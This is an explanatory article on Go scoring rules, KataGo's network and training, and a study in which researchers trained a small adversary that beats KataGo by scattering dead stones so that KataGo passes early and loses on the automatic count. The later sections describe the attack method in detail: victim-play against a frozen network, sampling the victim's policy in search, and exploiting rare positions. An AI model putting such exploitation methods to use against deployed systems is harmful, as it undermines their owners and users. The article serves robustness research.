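# Scoring errors in superhuman Go programs and what they show about learned rule knowledge

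## How a game of Go ends and how Go programs choose their moves

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, compete to control more of the board by the time play stops. Computer programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. KataGo, published by the programmer David Wu in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program, but it can still lose to opponents that amateurs can beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which KataGo passed, allowing the game to end, while it was behind on the official score. In other games, KataGo estimated that it was far ahead until about one move before it lost a large group of stones. Both failures involve either the final count or the judgment of which stones are safe, which determines that count.

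### Stones, liberties and living groups

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The players take turns placing a stone on one of its 361 crossing points, starting with Black. Stones never move, and they leave the board only by capture. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A stone has up to four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of the same colour that touch along a line form a group and share their liberties, so two adjacent stones in the middle have up to six between them. A group with no liberties left comes off the board. If a lone black stone has white stones above it, below it and to its left, White can capture it by playing on its last liberty, to the right.

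A player commits "suicide" by filling the last liberty of his own group without capturing anything. This is seldom a good move, and most rules forbid it. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* lists the Japanese, Chinese and American rules as forbidding suicide, and the New Zealand rules and the Ing rules (a Chinese-style set) as allowing it.

Some groups can never be captured, and this follows from the capture rule alone. Suppose Black has stones on the first four points of the second line, counting from a corner, and two more on the edge beneath them, at the second and fourth points. The corner point and the third edge point are empty, and each is enclosed by black stones, forming what players call an eye. The group is alive, meaning that White can never capture it, even by surrounding it completely. White would have to fill both eyes, but a white stone in either eye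 has no liberties while the other eye is open.

Suppose the black stone at the second edge point is gone and White has surrounded the group. Black now encloses three empty points in a row, and the group's survival depends on who plays the middle one first. Black would make two eyes by playing there. If White plays there first, Black can never make two eyes, and White could capture all five black stones in a few more moves. Competent players see this at once and play elsewhere, since Black cannot save the stones and White has no need to hurry, so the stones stay on the board. Stones that are still on the board but could not avoid capture if play went on are called "dead stones".

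Some groups live without eyes, in a standoff called seki. In a simple case, a black group and a white group share the same two empty points as their only liberties. If Black plays on one of the points, both groups have only the other left, and White plays there and captures the black group. White would lose its group the same way by playing first, so both players leave the position alone and both groups stay on the board. Rules differ on whether a player may count empty points surrounded by a group in seki. According to the British Go Association, the Japanese rules do not allow it and the others in its comparison do.

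A ko is a position that could repeat forever. Suppose a white stone has an empty point to its right and black stones on its other three sides, and the empty point has white stones on all four sides. Black can capture the white stone by playing on the empty point. The new black stone then has only one liberty, the point the white stone left, so White could recapture there, Black could capture again, and so on. Every rule set bans the immediate recapture by forbidding a player to restore the position from just before the opponent's last move. White must therefore play elsewhere first, preferably making a threat that Black must answer, and can then retake the ko. Longer cycles are rare. Japanese rules treat a game that falls into one as having no result, and American rules forbid the repetition.

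The final score also includes komi, the points White receives for moving second. Japanese players once played without it, then settled on 4½ points, and later raised it to 5½ and then 6½. The half point prevents a draw. If Black ends with 184 points on the board and White with 177, Black wins by half a point with a komi of 6½, and White wins by half a point with a komi of 7½.

### How people finish a game

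A player may pass instead of playing a stone. For most of the game, passing wastes a turn, but eventually every boundary is closed and no move gains anything. Play stops when both players pass in succession.

According to Wang and colleagues, the players then confer, agree which stones are dead, and remove them from the board before counting. If they cannot agree, they either play on until the position is clear or let a referee decide. Playing on settles most disputes because a player who claims that a group is dead can be asked to capture it.

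A game of Go can be scored in two ways. Under territory scoring, which the Japanese rules use, a player's score is the empty points surrounded plus the stones captured, including dead stones. Under area scoring, which the Chinese rules use, it is the empty points surrounded plus the player's own stones on the board. The British Go Association notes that the two methods usually agree to within a point. However, a needless move inside one's own territory loses a point under Japanese rules, while under area scoring it loses nothing once the neutral points between the two sides are filled. Players under Japanese rules therefore have a reason to leave dead stones uncaptured and settle their status by agreement.

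The agreement replaces moves that nobody plays, and it can change the result. In the corner where White has played the middle point, two human players would give White all eight points under area scoring, even though five black stones still stand there. If nobody removed those stones, Black would score five points for them, White would score one for the killing stone, and the two empty points would count for neither player because they touch both colours. That would shift the margin by twelve points, more than enough to change the winner of a close game. Computers often play under rules that don't include this agreement. KataGo always scores the board automatically. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the short and exact form of area scoring used most often in its training, every stone left on the board counts as alive, though KataGo's own version has a modest exception.

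### How a program picks a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. KataGo's central component is a neural network, a large mathematical function with numbers that training adjusts. The network takes the board position and recent moves as input and produces two outputs that guide play.

One output is a probability for each possible move. The part of the network that computes it is the policy network. On an empty board it spreads its probability over 361 points and the pass, and the pass is simply one more entry in the list: nothing sets it apart as the move that may end the game. The other output is the value estimate, the network's estimate of the chance of winning from the position. (KataGo's network has further outputs, among them an ownership prediction for each point of the board, which serve mainly to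 speed up training.)

A program can play quickly from the policy network alone, choosing a move that the network rates as probable. Researchers call this playing without search. Normally, the program first looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The search starts from the position on the board and walks down through moves it has already examined. At each step it chooses a move by weighing how good the positions beyond it have been on average and how probable the policy network rates it, giving more weight to that probability when the search has examined the move less. On the opponent's turns it makes the same calculation from the opponent's side. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree, includes its value in the averages of all the positions on the path that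 led there, and starts another walk.

A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines in this way before it moves. When the visits run out, the program generally plays the move that received the most. This tends to be a move that looked promising at the start and still did as the tree beneath it grew. A move that the policy network gives a very low probability may get hardly any visits, so a short search can miss it even if it is the best move on the board.

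If a walk reaches the end of the game, for instance because both sides have passed, the search uses the actual result, which ordinary program code calculates under the rules in force. At every other position in the tree, it relies on the network's estimate.

The network learns that judgement through self-play, without human games. The program plays a very large number of games against itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the policy network to bring its probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured, and adjusts the value estimate to better predict who won. The search plays better than the policy network alone, so copying it improves the policy network, which in turn improves later searches. In the public stage of KataGo's training, which volunteers run on their own machines, a full search during self-play took 1,500 visits, and a smaller one, used for moves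 that matter less to training, took 250. Wang and colleagues put the training of the network they studied at 56.6 million games and the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip.

Self-play should leave few weaknesses, because a flaw that is easy to exploit makes the program lose games against itself, and training then removes it. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training, however, covers only the positions that come up. If neither copy of the program ever steers towards a certain kind of position, the network gets almost no practice in it, and its results against itself will not show the gap.

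### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a KataGo network playing without search on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Nobody had measured the network directly against professionals, so they started from ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's researchers that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players while searching 80,000 visits a move. They assumed that it was at least 400 points above the top human player at the time, who was rated 3,845, and added 150 points for a later, stronger version, which gave 4,395. KataGo's original 2019 network was about equal to that version. The network they studied was the strongest with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments. Without search, it won only 27 of 3,200 games against the original network at 1,600 visits, a gap of some 823 points.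 Raising the original from 1,600 to 80,000 visits would add another 834. Subtracting both from 4,395 leaves 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

KataGo's rating rises quickly with search. At eight visits per move, it is rated about 3,063, among the top 500 players in the world. It becomes superhuman beyond roughly 128 visits, and at 512 its rating is near 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human's.

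These figures are rough. A record of 20 wins out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, and the step from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is an extrapolation. The extrapolation looks cautious, because it adds just under 150 points for each doubling of the search, while the estimate on KataGo's training site is roughly 150 to 250 for each doubling of speed. For play without search, a separate check gives a similar result. On the Go server KGS, bots running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked 31st to 35th, among players in Europe's top 100. Online ranks are weak evidence, since people play less carefully online and some cheat. The most important assumption is that strength is transitive, meaning that a program that beats a strong player will also beat anyone that player beats. This holds well enough among ordinary opponents to make ratings useful, but it can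 fail completely against an opponent built to exploit one program.

KataGo has grown stronger since. The page for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, a side project for small boards, lists version 1.18.1 as the newest release. The public training run had produced more than 106 million games by November 2026, and its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Earlier KataGo networks were mainly convolutional, a design that processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo has officially supported transformers only since 29 July 2026.

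Eight days earlier, KataGo, probably using one of the older networks, had lost a best-of-three match in Seoul to Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin took Black with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones already on the board, and had much more time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on level terms, and that the organisers chose the conditions to give both sides a roughly equal chance. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones were worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Twenty seconds is still a long time for a program. Wang and colleagues mention that ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and at anything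 near that rate 20 seconds would allow tens of thousands.

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. He won the second by 4½ points, after choosing an opening with a long, settled sequence of moves that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He came under heavy pressure in the middle game and at one point thought he had lost, but he held on through exact play at the end. He won the deciding game on 21 July by 11½ points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong business paper 信報, describes that game as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle game. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), in the Korean daily 서울신문, also attributes the win to his avoiding fights.

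Shin won two of the three games through ordinary strong play, and no scoring error was involved. The handicap put him well ahead at the start of each game, and in those two he kept enough of the lead to win. Both winning margins were smaller than his head start, which fits this explanation, because a program that loses a large group it had counted as safe typically loses dozens of points.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and one of Wang's co-authors, beat KataGo before Shin did. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and even beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, by copying a trick from a program that most amateurs can beat. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo.

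## How a computer scores a game and what the network has to learn

For most of the history of Go, a game ended when both players agreed that it was over. In the forum thread *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, Bill Spight, who has designed Go rules, writes that written rules replaced this agreement with passes, usually two in a row, and that they settle disputes by further play instead of a leading player's opinion. A program that plays millions of games against itself can't settle by agreement which stones are dead, so it needs a rule that turns any final board into a result.

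### Scoring without agreement

David Wu listed his requirements for such a rule in another thread, *KataGo planned rules*, while he was drafting KataGo's approximation of Japanese rules. Players must decide everything by taking turns. The program may not play on hypothetically on a copy of the board to find out whether a group is dead. Every action must be a pass or belong to a point on the board, which limits the choice to 362 actions on a full-sized board and rules out sending the opponent a list of groups to agree on. The rules must also give a result when the players are very bad, even if they play at random or end the game too early by mistake. This last requirement is unavoidable because KataGo's first training games are random play, and two random players cannot settle which stones are dead.

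Wu also says that most area-scoring rules already meet his conditions, at least when their provisions for agreement between people are left out. Japanese rules are harder, and KataGo adds two phases of play to imitate them.

Go programmers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rewording of the New Zealand rules that *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) sets out in ten short statements. Each point of the board is black, white or empty, and the key term is "reach". A point reaches a colour other than its own if a path of adjacent points leads from it to a point of that colour, and every point before the last has the same colour as the starting point. For example, an empty point reaches Black if a path along the lines connects it to a black stone through empty points only.

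A player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An empty point that reaches both colours counts for neither player. To count the empty points, a program can start at any one of them, find all the empty points connected to it, and note which colours border that region. If only one colour does, the whole region belongs to that player.

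The rules also use "reach" to define captures. After placing a stone, a player removes any opposing stones that do not reach an empty point, then any of their own that do not. A move may not recreate any earlier arrangement of the whole board. Two passes in a row end the game.

These rules don't use the concepts of life, death or eyes. Tromp and Taylor mention removing dead stones only in a comment, as a shortcut for people. After two passes the players may agree on which points to empty, and after four passes the game ends with the board as it stands. Taylor says the core rules are exactly what a computer or a game theorist needs.

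*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a University of Alberta teaching handout, shows the difference on a board of two rows and three columns. Black's two stones fill the middle column, and a white stone stands in one corner of the left column. The two empty points on the right reach only Black, so they count for Black. The empty point on the left touches both colours, so it counts for neither player. Black has four points to White's one and wins by three. If the players agree that the white stone is dead, Black wins by six, the same margin as if they had played on perfectly.

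### Stones that no sequence of moves can capture

Capturing every dead stone takes many moves that matter little for training. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) therefore relaxed the Tromp-Taylor rules slightly for KataGo's self-play, so that a player need not capture enemy stones in territory where the player's own groups are provably safe. These groups must be pass-alive, which KataGo's rules page defines as meaning that no series of moves by the opponent can capture them, even if their owner always passes.

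A program can check this without trying out any moves, by a method that David Benson published in 1976. To find the pass-alive black groups, it first lists all the black groups and all the regions that black stones enclose. A region here is a connected set of points that are not black, so it may contain white stones. A region is "vital" to a group if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that group. The program then repeats two steps:

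1. Remove from the list every black group that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Remove every region that touches a black group no longer on the list.

When neither step removes anything more, the groups that remain are pass-alive. The program does the same for White.

The method works because two vital regions protect a group as two eyes do. The group keeps a liberty in each region for as long as the region has an empty point, so the white stone that fills the first one is suicide. The second step is necessary because several groups may share the job of enclosing a region. If White can capture one of them, the region is open. Removals can therefore spread: one weak group takes its regions off the list, and a neighbour that needed one of those regions may then be left with a single vital region and go too. (The method needs a small adjustment where the rules allow suicide of several stones.)

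A corner group with two one-point eyes meets Benson's standard, because each eye is a vital region. Any competent player would also call a surrounded Black group alive if it encloses four empty points in a row along the edge, because if White plays on one of the two middle points, Black plays on the other and has two eyes. But Benson's method removes this group at the first step, because the four points are a single region. If Black kept passing, White could fill the points one by one and capture the group. Programs that solve life-and-death problems exactly use the strict standard too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* gives an example in which White answers an attack with a move that achieves "unconditional life", another name for the same property.

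KataGo's rule has to identify safe territory as well as safe stones. A region is pass-alive territory for Black if every black group that borders it is pass-alive and at most one point in it is not next to a pass-alive black group. The second condition stops White from living inside, because a living white group would need two eyes, each on a point that touches no black stone, and the region has at most one such point.

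Before counting, KataGo removes each colour's stones from the other colour's pass-alive territory. It then scores the board by the ordinary Tromp-Taylor method. Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the study by Wang and colleagues, quoted this procedure in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a Reddit thread started by the user xutw21. KataGo also ends a self-play game as soon as every point belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory, because the score can no longer change.

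This exception covers far fewer stones than people would call dead. A wide territory has many points away from its walls, so it fails the test even if nobody could capture the walls. KataGo leaves the opponent's stones inside it on the board and counts them.

### One board with two winners

An example board shows how much can depend on this. Komi is 6.5, as in the games Wang and colleagues used for their evaluation. Black owns a 90-point corner, made up of black stones and the empty points behind them. White has sealed off the corner and dominates the rest of the board, which has 60 white stones, 20 scattered black stones that could not escape capture, and 191 empty points. These empty points are all connected, so each of them reaches both colours.

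| Part of the board | Points | Owner if the players remove dead stones | Owner under Tromp-Taylor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 90 | Black | Black |
| White stones | 60 | White | White |
| Scattered black stones | 20 | White | Black |
| Empty points around them | 191 | White | nobody |
| **Result with komi** | | **White wins, 277.5 to 90** | **Black wins, 110 to 66.5** |

Two human players would take the 20 black stones off the board and give White 271 points plus komi, for a lead of 187.5. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, White loses by 43.5 instead. Most of this change comes from the empty points, which don't count for White because they connect to black stones. A single black stone would have been enough to make White lose. With the other 19 gone, all 210 empty points on White's side of the board would still connect to that stone, and Black would win by 91 to 66.5.

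KataGo's exception does not help White. White's stones enclose one huge region and no small eyes, so no white group has the two vital regions it needs to be pass-alive. With no pass-alive territory to clear, the relaxed rule gives the same score as the original.

Black's corner need not be pass-alive either, because it counts for Black as long as it contains no white stones. Suppose it consists of 30 black stones and 60 connected empty points, and White has left one hopeless stone there. Black then scores only the 30 stones and the 20 scattered ones, and White wins 67.5 to 50. Gleave said of a real game that one white stone in the adversary's corner, even a dead one, would have given White the win. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's website for the study, the adversary in these games takes a corner, KataGo takes the rest, and the adversary places weak stones in KataGo's part.

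On the illustrative board, White would still win easily by playing on. White needs 44 more points and can get them by capturing the scattered stones or by fencing off an area that contains none of them. Under area scoring, these moves don't lower White's score. But if White passes, Black can pass too, which ends the game and gives Black the win.

### What the code does and what the network learns

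In KataGo, ordinary program code determines which moves are legal, removes captured stones, detects the end of the game and counts the final score. If both sides passed on the board above, the code would correctly record a win for Black. Until both sides pass, KataGo depends on learned estimates of when to pass, who is ahead and which stones are dead. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, makes this distinction in the discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, writing that KataGo was "programmed to be aware of" how uncaptured stones count, but that this does not mean its network learned it.

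Code also prepares much of what the network receives, so the division between them is not a clean one. Wu's 2019 network takes 18 yes-or-no marks for each point and ten numbers for the game as a whole. Some of the marks show which points are on the board, where each side's stones are and where the last five moves were. Another shows where a move would break the rule against repetition, so the network does not have to learn this from the history. The ten numbers include komi divided by 15, the form of the ko rule, whether suicide is legal, and which of the last five moves were passes.

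Other marks give the results of Go-specific calculations. Three show whether a stone's group has exactly one, two or three liberties. Groups with four and ten liberties look the same in these inputs, so the network would have to compute any finer count itself. Two more marks show each side's pass-alive area, which the code finds by Benson's method.

Four more marks concern ladders. In a ladder, one side threatens capture with every move, and the other can only extend its group by one stone, which again leaves it with a single way out. The chase can run diagonally across the whole board, and a distant stone may decide whether it succeeds. KataGo's code works this out and marks the stones that a ladder would capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier, as well as the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows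 the AlphaZero method more closely, does not receive these marks. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that a very small set of components in Leela Zero's network is responsible for its judgement of ladders. Leela Zero had to learn from its own games what KataGo's code computes, so it makes little sense to ask in general whether Go programs "know" ladders.

To test how much his help mattered, Wu did a shorter training run of about two days without the Go-specific inputs and without two small changes to the way games end. That network finished at 1,168 Elo on the scale he used for these comparisons, and the full method finished at 1,329. The full method reached 1,168 in about two thirds of the training time.

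### How the network learns which rules apply

KataGo can play under many rule sets with one network. Wu trained it by varying the rules at random from game to game and including the current settings in the input. Half the games banned any repetition of the whole board, and the other half banned it only if the same player was also to move. Suicide was legal in half the games. Komi came from a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 1, except in 5% of games, where the standard deviation was 10 to give the network experience with extreme values. Board sizes ranged from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, with full-sized boards making up 37.5% of games at first and 50% after two days. Wang and colleagues describe later training that also switched between area and territory scoring and between further variants.

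A setting in the input only distinguishes one kind of game from another, so the network has to learn what the setting means from games in which it affected the result. Komi decides every close game, so the network gets plenty of practice with it. Whether suicide is legal almost never changes who wins, so a network could ignore that input for a long time with little effect on its results. Similarly, the rule for counting uncaptured stones applies in every game under area scoring, but the network learns from it only when stones are left on the board and their status matters to the result.

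### What the network learns to predict

The result of a game is a poor training signal on its own, because several hundred moves yield a single win or loss with no indication of what led to it. KataGo's network therefore also learns to predict the final owner of each point and the final margin.

For the ownership target, let *o* be 1 if a player owns a point at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent owns it and 0.5 if they share it, and let *ô* be the network's prediction of *o*. Training adjusts the network to reduce a total error, to which each point adds −(1.5/*b*²) × *o* × log *ô* for each of the two players, where *b* is the width of the board. If the network gives White a 99% probability of owning a point, the logarithm contributes 0.01 if White ends up with it and 4.6 if Black does. Because the formula divides by *b*², the number of points, the whole board has a weight of 1.5, the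 same as the prediction of the winner.

Two smaller terms, each with a weight of 0.02, train the network to predict the final margin. One rewards the network for giving the exact margin a high probability. The other compares the running totals of the predicted and actual distributions, so the penalty is smaller for a prediction that is off by two points than for one that is off by forty.

Wu illustrates the benefit with a game that one side loses because it misjudged a single area. The result alone doesn't indicate which area was misjudged, but the ownership target produces a large error there. Without these extra targets, a two-day run ended at 1,139 Elo points instead of 1,329, a larger drop than removing the Go-specific inputs caused.

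The correct answers for all these predictions come from the code's count at the end of each self-play game. The ownership prediction is therefore a forecast of who will hold a point after both copies of the program have played the game out, not an estimate of who would get it if both sides passed now. On the illustrative board, if White usually goes on to capture the scattered stones, a good forecast gives White 271 points and an almost certain win, while an immediate count gives White 66.5 points and a loss. The network has no separate output for the immediate count, so it has to account for the difference in its choice of move, by giving the pass a low probability, and in its value estimate for the position after a pass.

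KataGo's network also handles a pass differently from other moves. It computes the probability of an ordinary move from calculations attached to that move's point on the board. A pass has no point, so the network computes its probability from averages and maximum values taken over the whole board. Whether a pass is safe may depend on one stray stone and the empty points that connect it to everything else, and the averages and maximums have to preserve this information.

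### How rarely self-play may punish an early pass

Some features of KataGo's training should make the network good at finishing games. AlphaZero's self-play let a program resign once it was clearly losing, so those games never reached the final count. KataGo plays every game to the end. Failed attacks often leave dead stones in the winner's territory, and under the self-play rules the winner usually has to capture them for the territory to count. Bigger wins are also worth more. Wu added a smaller bonus for the score to the value of winning (1) or losing (−1). At the end of the main run, this bonus was 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*), where *x* is the final margin and *x*₀ is the margin the network predicts before the search starts. On a full-sized board, finishing 20 points better than predicted is worth about 0.2, so clearing up dead stones can raise the total value even in a game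 that is already won.

Other factors make the danger of a pass harder to learn. An early pass does harm only if the opponent passes in reply. Otherwise, the player gets another turn and can repair the mistake. During self-play, both sides also use search, with hundreds of visits on the turns that count for training. If the search examines a pass and then a pass in reply, the code returns a loss and the program looks for another move. It then captures the stones, and the game is recorded as a win. The policy network can still learn to avoid the pass, because the search gave that move few visits. But when the search reliably avoids the mistake, the loss it would cause doesn't appear in the results, so the value estimate learns only that positions of this kind end well.

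Endgames that are already decided also contribute little to the training data. KataGo records only turns with a full search, a quarter of the total. If the losing side's estimated chance of winning, *p*, has been below 5% for five turns in a row, the program shortens its searches and records a position only with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (*p*/0.05). At *p* = 1% this is 28%, and it approaches 10% as the outcome becomes certain. Together, the two rules keep about one turn in forty from a completely decided ending, compared with one in four from a game that is still undecided. Training therefore discards most positions like the illustrative board, in which White seems certain to win.

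Wu also gave KataGo a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to identical scores. After a certain number of consecutive passes, KataGo also forbids moves inside pass-alive territory. Both changes save time at the end of a game. Neither should cause an early pass on the illustrative board, where the scores are very different, but they mean that most endings in the training data reward a prompt pass.

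Nobody seems to have published a count of how often an early pass leads to a worse result in self-play. In the thread that xutw21 started, Kellin Pelrine asked whether KataGo ever passes early enough in its own games to change the score. The LessWrong commenter suggested, only as a possibility, that positions like the adversary's are so rare in training that the network had little opportunity to learn about them. A member of Wang's team had argued that training teaches KataGo's network to do whatever KataGo does with search. That can hold only for positions that self-play reaches, and a program playing against itself gains little by scattering hopeless stones over an area it has already lost.

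## How an adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early

A program trained only to beat KataGo can gain a great deal from such stones. Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, built a board position designed to make KataGo fail, and the team then trained such a program, which they call an adversary. Gleave had used the same general approach in 2020 against programs that controlled simulated robots, but those programs performed well below human level, so it was unclear whether the approach would work on a strong one. KataGo's network might have been so close to perfect play that no opponent could do much better than break even against it. If it did have a serious weakness, finding it could have taken a great deal of computation, since KataGo's own training had not exposed it.

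### Training against a frozen victim

The opponent, or victim, was a copy of KataGo's network that the researchers kept fixed, so it could not adapt after losing. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was that the researchers could enter any position into the victim's network and read the outputs, though they did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has the same access.

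The researchers adapted KataGo's training program by replacing self-play with games between the adversary and its victim, KataGo, a method they call victim-play. The adversary's network learned only from positions in which it was the adversary's turn, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The network was also much smaller, with six blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and needed about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

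This small network started with random weights. The researchers had ruled out copying KataGo's, and they also expected a random start to encourage the network to search for weaknesses rather than become a slightly stronger Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong one, so it has few wins to learn from. KataGo's additional training targets helped because even a lost game shows who ended up with each point. The network could therefore learn something about Go before it started winning.

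The most important change was to the adversary's search. In ordinary self-play, the search can use the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves, because the opponent is the same program. The adversary's network would have predicted KataGo's moves poorly, so on KataGo's turns the search drew a move at random from KataGo's policy network, using the probabilities the network gave. KataGo plays almost exactly this way without search. The only difference is that KataGo also averages its policy over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, a step the researchers left out because it would have required up to eight times as much computation to simulate KataGo.

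On the adversary's own turns, the search followed the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* × *p*(*c*) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

*V*(*c*) is the average result estimated for the positions that follow the move, *p*(*c*) is the probability that the adversary's policy network gives the move, and *α* is a constant that sets how much this probability matters. *N* is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, and *n*(*c*) is the number examined from the move onwards. KataGo's search uses the same formula, but the adversary's version leaves positions where it is KataGo's turn out of both the averages and the counts, unless the game has ended there. The pass attack depends on this exception. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game ends at a position where KataGo would move next, and without the exception the search would leave out the result.

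If KataGo's policy network gives the pass a probability of 30% in some position, about three in ten of the adversary's search simulations that reach that position will include the pass. The search can then try a pass in reply, and if the count favours the adversary, the code returns a win. Moves that lead towards the position get higher average values and more visits, and training then makes the adversary's policy network more likely to choose them. A search that modelled KataGo as always playing the best reply would seldom explore this sequence, because the modelled KataGo would capture the stray stones before passing.

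### A series of stronger victims

KataGo's public archive holds networks from every stage of its training, and Wang and colleagues used six of them as victims, in increasing order of strength. The first was number 127, the strongest network with 20 blocks. Numbers 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505 followed, all with 40 blocks. The adversary moved on to the next victim once it was winning more than half its games against the current one. The researchers rated number 505 as a weak professional when it plays without search. None of the six victims used search during this training, while the adversary examined 600 positions before each move.

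The training games used boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with 35% on the full-sized board. KataGo trains with random variation in komi and various other rules, but the researchers turned this off because the adversary needed to win only under KataGo's relaxed version of the Tromp-Taylor rules.

The whole run took the equivalent of about 12 days on one A6000, a workstation graphics chip, or 20.4 days on a V100. This is 0.13% of the computation used to train network 505. The adversary played 91,800 games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. The small amount of computation is part of the evidence that the adversary found a specific weakness. With enough computation, someone could beat network 505 by training KataGo further to produce a better Go player, but this would reveal little about how the older network fails.

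For much of its training, the adversary won more than 90% of its games against both the first victim, number 127, and the last, number 505. Later, its win rate against number 127 fell to about 22%, while it continued to win nearly every game against number 505. Its margin of victory against number 505 kept growing even after its win rate neared 100%. The strongest saved version of the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against number 505 playing without search.

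Game theorists measure such a weakness by the player's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than against perfect play. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate exploitability exactly, but the success of any one adversary gives a minimum. Two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each win half their games, so an adversary that wins 99.9% shows that KataGo's network, playing without search, is almost as exploitable as a player can be. KataGo with a modest amount of search is much harder for this adversary to beat.

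### From the first corner to the final count

FAR AI's *Pass attack*, a web page with a collection of the games, describes play that leads to positions like the illustrative board. The adversary secures its corner and scatters weak stones over KataGo's area. KataGo then passes instead of capturing them, and the adversary passes too. The code counts the whole corner for the adversary but counts the empty points around the weak stones for neither player.

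In the first version of their study, from 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that these games averaged 95 moves, compared with 211 for games between professionals. Even without captures, a full-sized board has at least 266 empty points after 95 moves. KataGo's large expected score therefore consists mostly of empty points, which stray stones can take away from it.

On boards of 12 by 12 and smaller, the adversary sometimes plays around the edge instead of mainly in one corner. It wins on every board size from 7 by 7 upwards, always by getting KataGo to pass early, so playing in one corner is only one way to set up the early pass.

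### What the two networks predicted

The researchers examined 250 games between the adversary and KataGo's network 505, which played without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the three in which it did not pass. When the researchers banned KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games, which shows that the early passes caused the losses.

After its last move in each of the 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. Its network predicted an average lead of 134.5 points, with a standard deviation of 27.9. Leaving komi aside, that lead is equivalent to holding about 248 of the board's 361 points, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.26 points.

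In the games it lost, KataGo's last move was a pass. The adversary could then win by ending the game immediately, so a good estimate of KataGo's chances would have been close to zero. The prediction of a large lead would have been right only if the adversary had played on.

The adversary's network predicted the same games very accurately, estimating a 98.6% chance of winning when the adversary won 98.8% of them. At the adversary's second-to-last move, the mean squared error of the predicted score (the average squared difference between prediction and result) was 3.18 for the adversary's network and 49,742 for KataGo's. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 1.8 and 223 points. The second is close to the 221-point gap between KataGo's average predicted lead and its average loss.

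Wang and colleagues conclude that nothing fundamental prevents neural networks from predicting these results. The comparison supports this well, because the adversary's network was a small version of KataGo's design, so the larger network is unlikely to have lacked the capacity. The researchers conjecture that KataGo mispredicted the results because the positions were too different from those in its self-play.

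The adversary's network also had an easier task. It trained under a single set of rules and on many games that ended this way, while KataGo's network has to handle many rule sets and every kind of position in strong play. The adversary's last move is a pass in reply to KataGo's, so its second-to-last move normally comes before KataGo has passed. To predict the margin to within about two points at that move, the network had to predict the pass as well as the count. Its accuracy therefore reflects what it learned about one opponent's habits as well as the scoring rule. A network that scored final positions perfectly, but predicted that KataGo would capture the stray stones first, would have been wrong by more than 200 points.

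### Scripts that play without a neural network

A program can beat a neural network in two rather different ways. It can follow a simple plan that the network handles badly, or it can find precise patterns that happen to disrupt the network's calculations, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program misidentify it. To see which of these explained the wins, Wang and colleagues wrote four simple scripts based partly on what the adversary did:

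- **Edge** plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- **Spiral** fills the same rings in a fixed, anticlockwise order.
- **Random** plays any legal move at random.
- **Mirror** copies KataGo's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board, or plays the nearest legal move if that point is taken.

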